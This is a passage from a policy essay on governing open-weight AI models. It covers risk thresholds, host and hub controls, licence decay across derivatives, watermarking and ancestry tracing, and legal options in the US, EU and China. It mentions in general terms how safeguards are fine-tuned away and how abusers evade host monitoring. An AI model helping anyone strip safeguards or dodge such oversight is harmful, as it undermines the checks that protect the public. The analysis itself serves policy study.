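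A delay of 11 to 14 days is enough for a software project to fix a flaw that a partner reports, but not for slower organisations to replace old systems. The model card gives benchmark scores but not what the partners found or what result would have stopped the release, so it is hard to tell whether the tests could have changed Z.AI's decision or only its timing. Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

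Even a careful developer controls only its own releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Why open weights get stricter thresholds

A 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues for Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release or access for approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

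The zone depends on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights makes the first three worse, because people can run the model anywhere, the developer can't exclude anyone, and a skilled team can train the model to be more dangerous. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should be treated as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

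Suppose a closed service stops nine out of ten attempts at misuse. If the developer publishes the weights and the same people make the same attempts, ten times as many get through. A threshold that was reasonable for the service would be too lenient for the open model.

The difference matters most in the yellow zone, where the usual measures for a closed model are customer checks, filters and oversight of use. A developer loses all of these when it publishes the weights. A staged release gives the developer time to test the model and defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the model itself less dangerous. A yellow-zone model should therefore reach the final stage only if the testing or the preparation has brought the risk down.

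Tse and colleagues also recommend testing a model again whenever its training, tools or form of release changes materially. For example, later training more than doubled GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score without any change to the base model.

Under the framework, developers rate their own models by judging the four factors together instead of testing each one separately. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosts, hubs and other outsiders to limit the harm.

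### What hosts can refuse

Hosts have some control over who uses large models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 GB at 8 bits each, so most people who want to use it will pay a host. The host has the customer's payment details, can scan prompts and answers, and can close the account.

Hosts commonly forbid illegal use in their terms, but they differ in how much they check for it. Together AI has offered moderation models such as Meta's Llama Guard as an optional setting, which a customer planning misuse would leave off. Amazon's Bedrock runs automated abuse checks and lets customers add stricter filters.

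Privacy promises limit what a host can detect. A host with zero data retention can still scan each prompt as it arrives, but it can't look back over a month of requests that each seemed harmless on its own. Deleting prompts reduces what thieves can steal, but it leaves fewer records for investigating misuse.

Strict filters can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios, so it used GLM-5.2. A host that blocked all such requests to GLM-5.2 would have left Hugging Face with the same problem.

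A developer can use its licence to influence hosts. According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence is close to MIT, a standard permissive licence, with one added condition. Companies that sell access to the model or to fine-tuning must pass a Z.AI security review if they and their affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in twelve months. The condition covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not independent hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks, or companies that only pass requests on to another host. As a safety measure, this seems backwards, because the largest clouds are probably already the best equipped to detect abuse. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under plain MIT, without this condition.

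### Ways around a host

People can run smaller models at home without a host, and compression makes this possible for some large models too. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB. That is only about 2.3 bits per weight, so the compressed model probably loses some ability. Two of Nvidia's DGX Spark machines would hold it, and they would cost about $13,900 at the price Dragos listed.

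Renting hardware costs less up front. Two H200 processors have enough memory for the compressed version and together cost $6.30 an hour at Together AI's lowest rate. A full 8-bit copy fits on eight, which cost about $25 an hour. The rental company knows who pays but normally doesn't see the prompts, because the customer runs the software. It could check customers' identities before renting out large machines, though a criminal might use a stolen identity or a front company.

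A customer refused by one host can also try others, including hosts in other countries. Suppose 16 hosts sold the same model and each independently turned away 95% of abusive customers. An abusive customer who tried all 16 would still have a 56% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Sharing warnings between hosts would lower that chance, but only among the hosts that take part.

Strict rules could push abusers towards less careful hosts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open models moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. This is a stronger objection to banning a model than to checking customers. If checks drive a determined group to a private server, hosts can no longer monitor that group, but the checks still stop people who lack the money or skill to make the same move.

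Hosts therefore have the most power over unskilled people who want the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk from frontier open models to come from well-resourced actors, who depend least on hosts. However, if one of those actors published an altered copy that ordinary users could run, hosts could refuse to serve it.

### Removing models and restricting downloads

Model hubs can delete a page or let an uploader approve each person who asks to download a model. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* page shows how approval could work. It reproduces Z.AI's application form for security partners, and someone reviews each request before granting access.

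Limiting downloads to approved users works only while everyone who has the files keeps them private. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Limiting downloads can still be useful for a short test with a few trusted partners, but it offers much less protection than keeping the weights on the developer's machines.

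Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that dangerous models would not be easy to get if the government banned them, because people need a hub to download them or a large cloud company to run them. Removing a model from a hub can make it harder to find, but the hub has to act early. By 2 September, about a week after GLM-5.3's release, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the model.

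Copies on the same hub make removal harder. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 later listed 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. Deleting the original page would leave all 40 in place unless the hub removed them too. Even then, people could upload them again under other names.

Models banned from one hub can also reappear on another. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model hub Civitai banned models made to depict real people. The news site 404 Media then found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues note that hubs struggle to identify models that break their rules, partly because there are so many. People fine-tuned thousands of the text models in circulation specifically to disable safeguards.

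### Licence restrictions that disappear

Some developers forbid harmful uses in their licences. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 17.8% of a sample of 500 leading models had a custom licence with rules on use, and another 3.4% were versions of Google's Gemma, which has a separate use policy. About 61% had permissive licences. Adding a use policy to a permissive licence may have little effect. Apache 2.0, for example, grants such broad rights that a separate list of banned uses conflicts with it.

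A ban in a licence also has to be enforced. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Judging by noze's account, GLM-5.3's licence contains no such ban, although Z.AI delayed the model because of its hacking ability.

Licence restrictions often disappear when someone publishes a derivative of a model. The new weights keep most of the original model's abilities, but the licence terms appear on the new page only if the uploader copies them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists several ways the terms can be lost. For example, someone may take a model whose licence bans certain harmful uses and publish a derivative under a licence without those bans.

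Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, used 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face to measure how quickly restrictions on harmful use disappear from later versions of a model. They followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models that had such restrictions. The share that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.3 steps, where a step might be a round of fine-tuning or quantisation.

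They also checked whether the public information was complete and consistent enough to judge which terms applied. It was for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of models seven steps away. Where it wasn't, the main reason was missing information. A missing restriction doesn't prove that anyone broke the licence, and the original terms may still be legally binding. But a company that wants to obey them may have no practical way to find out what they are.

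Ordinary software packages kept their terms better. In a comparison with Python packages, the average strictness of licences fell by more than half in the first two steps, then roughly levelled off. Software usually includes a file that lists the packages it depends on and that other programs can read, but altered weights have no such list.

Xu and colleagues simulated rules that a hub could use to address missing licence information. Under one rule, a model with no stated licence would inherit its parents' strictest terms. This made almost no difference until the hub enforced it for well over half of the affected models, because many family trees contained no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. When the hub enforced this for three-quarters of the unlabelled models, the point at which fewer than a fifth of descendants could be judged moved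 from 7 steps to about 20 on average. However, the simulation tests only whether licence information is present, and uploaders could declare the wrong licence.

### Tracing a derivative to its source

The simplest way to trace a model is to read what its uploader wrote about it. Xu and colleagues' software does this, and they checked its results against another AI model's reading of the same pages. Of the parent links the software reported, 94% were correct, and it found 94% of the links that existed. But it gave a false parent to 31% of the models that had none. These figures also don't account for dishonest uploaders, who can leave out the parent's name.

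Watermarks are meant to work without the uploader's help. In some cases, the serving software adds a pattern to the text as it picks tokens, but anyone who runs the model can turn this off. Developers can instead train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. These marks are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which text watermarks became undetectable after common changes such as quantisation, fine-tuning or merging two models. Someone can also train a new model on the marked model's answers, and the new model won't inherit a mark in the original's weights.

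Ancestry tests, which don't require a mark, compare the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other or was trained independently. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but comparing a new upload with everything on Hugging Face would take over two million tests. Current methods are also less reliable when a model has several parents or when someone has deliberately disguised its origin.

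Neither watermarks nor ancestry tests have a generally accepted error rate. Casper and colleagues found no standard benchmark for how well watermarks survive realistic combinations of changes, and they warn that users of either method must allow for false and missed matches. The risk of a false match grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose a hub compares each upload with 500 popular base models, and the test wrongly links one unrelated pair in a thousand. An original model would then have a 39% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). At one error in a million, the chance would be 0.05%. A hub could use the less accurate test to choose models for closer inspection, but it shouldn't remove a model on that evidence alone.

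In practice, people sometimes trace a model by luck, as when a developer spotted Kimi's name in data from Cursor's service.

Finding the original model doesn't identify the person who misused it, since everyone who downloads a public model gets the same files. A host can usually connect a harmful answer to a customer's account if it has kept the records. If the model ran on a private machine, investigators have to find the person through other evidence, such as payments, network records or any stolen data.

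## The case for legal limits, and the law so far

Developers, hosts and hubs adopt most of their controls voluntarily. Whether governments should require more became a major dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

### What companies and campaigners want

On 24 July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". More than 230 organisations have signed, according to Lawfare. Many of them, including Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten, have a direct commercial interest. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined a few days late, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined.

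Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban. He wants the US to keep advanced chips out of China and to act against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose tiered release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They suggest that in future developers might give some weights only to verified users with an approved purpose.

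None of these groups wants to ban open weights as a category. They differ mainly over how much evidence should justify delaying a release. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests beforehand. This difference matters a lot for open-weight models, because by the time someone demonstrates a harm, it is too late to withhold the model.

### An argument for restricting some releases

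The case for a legal limit has five premises:

1. A developer cannot undo a release.
2. People can remove a released model's safeguards.
3. Some capabilities would cause grave harm if many people had them.
4. Other defences against that harm will not be ready in time.
5. A legal restriction would reduce access in practice.

If all five hold for a particular model, a government has good reason to delay or stop its release.

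The open letter concedes that a release is irreversible, but that matters less if hardly anyone can run the model. A senior engineer at Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, made this point to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that only the United States has enough computing power to threaten China with such a model, and that it already has better ones. This is more reassuring about states than about criminals, because a criminal group doesn't need to serve millions of users and can rent enough hardware to run a compressed GLM-5.3 for about six dollars an hour.

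Safeguards would be harder to remove if dangerous knowledge had never been in the weights. Amodei cites research on putting sensitive subjects in separate modules, and Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant designs. So far, though, researchers have demonstrated filtering training data and using separate modules only on models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a user can still put the missing documents in the prompt. A law could allow for progress by exempting any model that still fails dangerous tasks after outside experts have tried to retrain it.

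Sceptics of the third premise reply that no open model is known to have caused a catastrophe. Amodei's main example, from biology, is a prediction that a sufficiently capable future model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce. The premise requires only that one such capability eventually exists, and it is compatible with the tests of gpt-oss and Inkling, which found little added danger.

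The fourth premise could justify a limit that never ends, since defences are never complete. A government could avoid this by tying the limit to a specific defence, such as screening DNA orders, and setting an expiry date. It would still have to decide whether the delay was worthwhile. Suppose a three-month delay costs the public $3 billion in lost benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $500 billion of damage. If three months of preparation would halve the damage, the delay saves $2.5 billion on average, slightly less than it costs. If the chance is 2%, the delay saves $5 billion. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so this kind of calculation is unlikely to settle a close case.

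The fifth premise is the weakest when one country acts alone. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. In the figures from early December, Amazon's Ergo was well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding Ergo would have denied attackers very little. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Until China does, the case for legal limits is stronger for a model that would be the most dangerous one available than for one that is catching up.

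### Concentration of power, competition and defence

The open letter's case against limits also rests on several premises:

1. Limits on open weights would leave the most capable AI with a few companies.
2. Those companies could charge too much, lock customers in or fail in ways outsiders can't detect.
3. Broad access helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

Amodei's proposal would weaken the first premise by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Open weights may also not spread power very widely, since the largest models need racks of Nvidia processors. Still, at least 16 companies outside China can sell the same DeepSeek model, while Anthropic decides who sells Claude. Testing rules could narrow that choice if only large developers can afford to comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks,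 an adviser to President Trump, has warned of regulatory capture, in which rules entrench the largest companies. Publicly funded tests would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the delay from testing also hurts small companies more.

The letter calls closed models "single points of failure". A popular open model can be one too, because its derivatives can inherit its flaws, but outsiders can look for those flaws and repair their own copies. Amodei is more worried about power in the hands of authoritarian states, which could keep their strongest models secret whatever the law on open weights. But a licensing law would also give governments power over who may publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under US law, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.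 In other fields where officials must approve speech in advance, US courts have required quick decisions and prompt judicial review.

Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more. Who gains more probably differs by field, because software makers can protect people much faster than vaccine makers can. A delay that makes sense for a model with dangerous biological skills might do more harm than good for one that finds software flaws. This favours separate tests and limits for each field over a single threshold for "dangerous" models.

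### Rules in force or about to be

| Rule | Legal force | Which models or developers | Special terms for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Less paperwork below that level |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | None |
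| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Models above a classified threshold for hacking skill | Not public |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Risks sorted into grades | Advice on using open-source models |

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption covers developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that requires some commercial users to get separate permission doesn't qualify, so Kimi K3's revenue condition would rule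 it out.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Inkling has 41 billion active weights and 45 trillion training tokens, so its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Unless Thinking Machines Lab could show that the presumption was wrong, it would have to test Inkling for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, even though Inkling has an Apache 2.0 licence.

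In the EU, someone who alters a model becomes a provider with legal duties if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model, or about nine times the threshold, so it would count as a provider. But fully fine-tuning Inkling on 20 million tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/750,000 of the threshold. Someone who only removes a model's refusals will almost never reach the threshold, even though that change matters more for safety than most large ones.

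Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, and it can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order takes effect mainly through hubs and hosts.

California's SB 53 begins to apply at 10²⁶ training operations. Inkling's pretraining took about a ninth of that, so many open-weight developers probably fall outside the law. Developers it covers must publish a report on a model by the time they publish its weights, which counts as deployment. The larger ones must also publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments. Neither California nor New York requires permission for a release.

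Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An open-weight developer could comply fully without reporting any incidents, because it can't see what happens on private machines.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified test of hacking skill and decide which scores make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model whose dangerous capabilities are in biology.

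In October the government still hadn't published the framework. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers as unsettled, so its treatment of open weights is uncertain too. Tech Policy Press published the argument that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they should still face the risk requirements that apply to closed ones.

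### What export controls can reach

Export controls work on things that a government can stop at a border or a company can withhold from a customer, most clearly chips. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote use of chips extends these controls to cloud services. Controls can also cover weights that a developer keeps private. In January 2025 the US issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect, and by August 2026 nothing had replaced it, according to Cheung and Wang.

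Their conclusion that the US has no legal tool for controlling model weights is too strong for closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that had already published its weights could not have complied this way.

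Once anyone can download a model, its weights count as published and generally fall outside US export rules. Congress could change that, but developers would then have to check who was downloading their models. Just Security says this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse within the US.

Chip controls affect models that developers haven't trained yet, and the effect is hard to measure. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. Yet the best Chinese open models trail closed ones by only about three months on general tests. Amodei attributes much of China's progress to distillation, which needs far less computing power than training from scratch.

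The controls may also encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets foreign hosts serve the models. Chinese chip makers can also adapt their products to a published model, which weakens Nvidia's advantage in software.

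### Measures against Chinese models

American officials have several options short of a ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered one of them, adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. The list restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, and American hosts still sell its GLM models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) therefore probably overstates the effect when it says the listings would have effectively barred US companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence.

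Sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July 2026, could do much more, because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement to sell Kimi K3, so sanctions on Moonshot could make those sales unlawful. The effect on a model under the MIT licence is less clear, because the licence requires no contract or payment. Legislators could also make hosts liable for harm from Chinese models, an idea that Lawfare mentions.

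Several states, beginning with Texas in January 2025, have taken the milder step of barring DeepSeek from government devices. Another proposal would require labels showing a model's country of origin. Cursor's customers would have learned from such a label that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but legislators would have to define how much retraining makes a Chinese model American. Most large US open releases in early 2026 derived from Chinese ones, so that definition would affect much of the American industry.

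Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US should instead make safer open-weight models a national priority. This would give hosts an alternative if Chinese supply ended. But it wouldn't make the Chinese models already in circulation safer, and criminals would still choose whichever model helped them most.

### China's framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. The 2025 version contained the Chinese government's first authoritative discussion of risks from open weights, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), version 3.0 puts more emphasis on grading risks and matching measures to the grade. It also warns that AI systems may improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control.

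The framework is guidance. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies. The interviewer says the framework also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Those limits would affect users more than they would affect developers deciding whether to publish.

Chinese scholars have proposed going further. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of regulation at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would only have to register basic models, frontier models would need a security assessment, and models that bear on national security would generally stay closed. Huang Li wants to bar publication of any model whose parameters could be used to find system vulnerabilities, a rule that, taken literally, would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3.

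Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on a tiered system, while Webster thinks it hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. The record so far fits Webster's view better. The Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, but the tiers hadn't become law by August, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights seven weeks after Framework 3.0 appeared. Beijing has the power to stop such releases, but its binding rules on generative AI currently apply mainly to services offered to the public in China, so it regulates hosting much more closely than the publication of weights.

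### Banning hosts or banning downloads

A ban on hosting a named model would stop American companies from selling access to it, but people could still download it. If the law banned downloads instead, hubs could no longer offer the files, but hosts that already had them could keep hosting the model.

| User | If only hosting is banned | If only downloading is banned |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up that buys Kimi K3 by the token | Loses its American suppliers | Keeps any supplier that already has the files |
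| A university lab that studies small models | Can continue | Loses lawful access to new copies |
| A beginner who wants help with hacking | Has to find a foreign host or run a model alone | Can ask an American host, which may refuse and keep records |
| A criminal group with two programmers | Can download the model and rent machines | Can get it from a foreign hub or another copy |

Neither ban would do much to stop the criminal group. Amodei similarly argues that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. A hosting ban would make things harder for the beginner, but it would also cut off every ordinary customer of the largest models. Some might turn to the developer's own service in China, which would be worse for their privacy.

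Requiring hosts to check customers and watch for abuse would keep some of the protection with fewer drawbacks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to deal with misuse. If the requirement involved keeping long records, it would conflict with zero data retention, so a law would have to specify what hosts must keep and for how long.

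A download ban has the most effect before the first copy is public, when it amounts to a ban on publishing. A government can enforce that ban against a developer in its own country because the developer's staff and assets are known. After publication, the government has to pursue hubs and everyone who already has a copy. At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from China, so China's government is best able to stop the next one before release.
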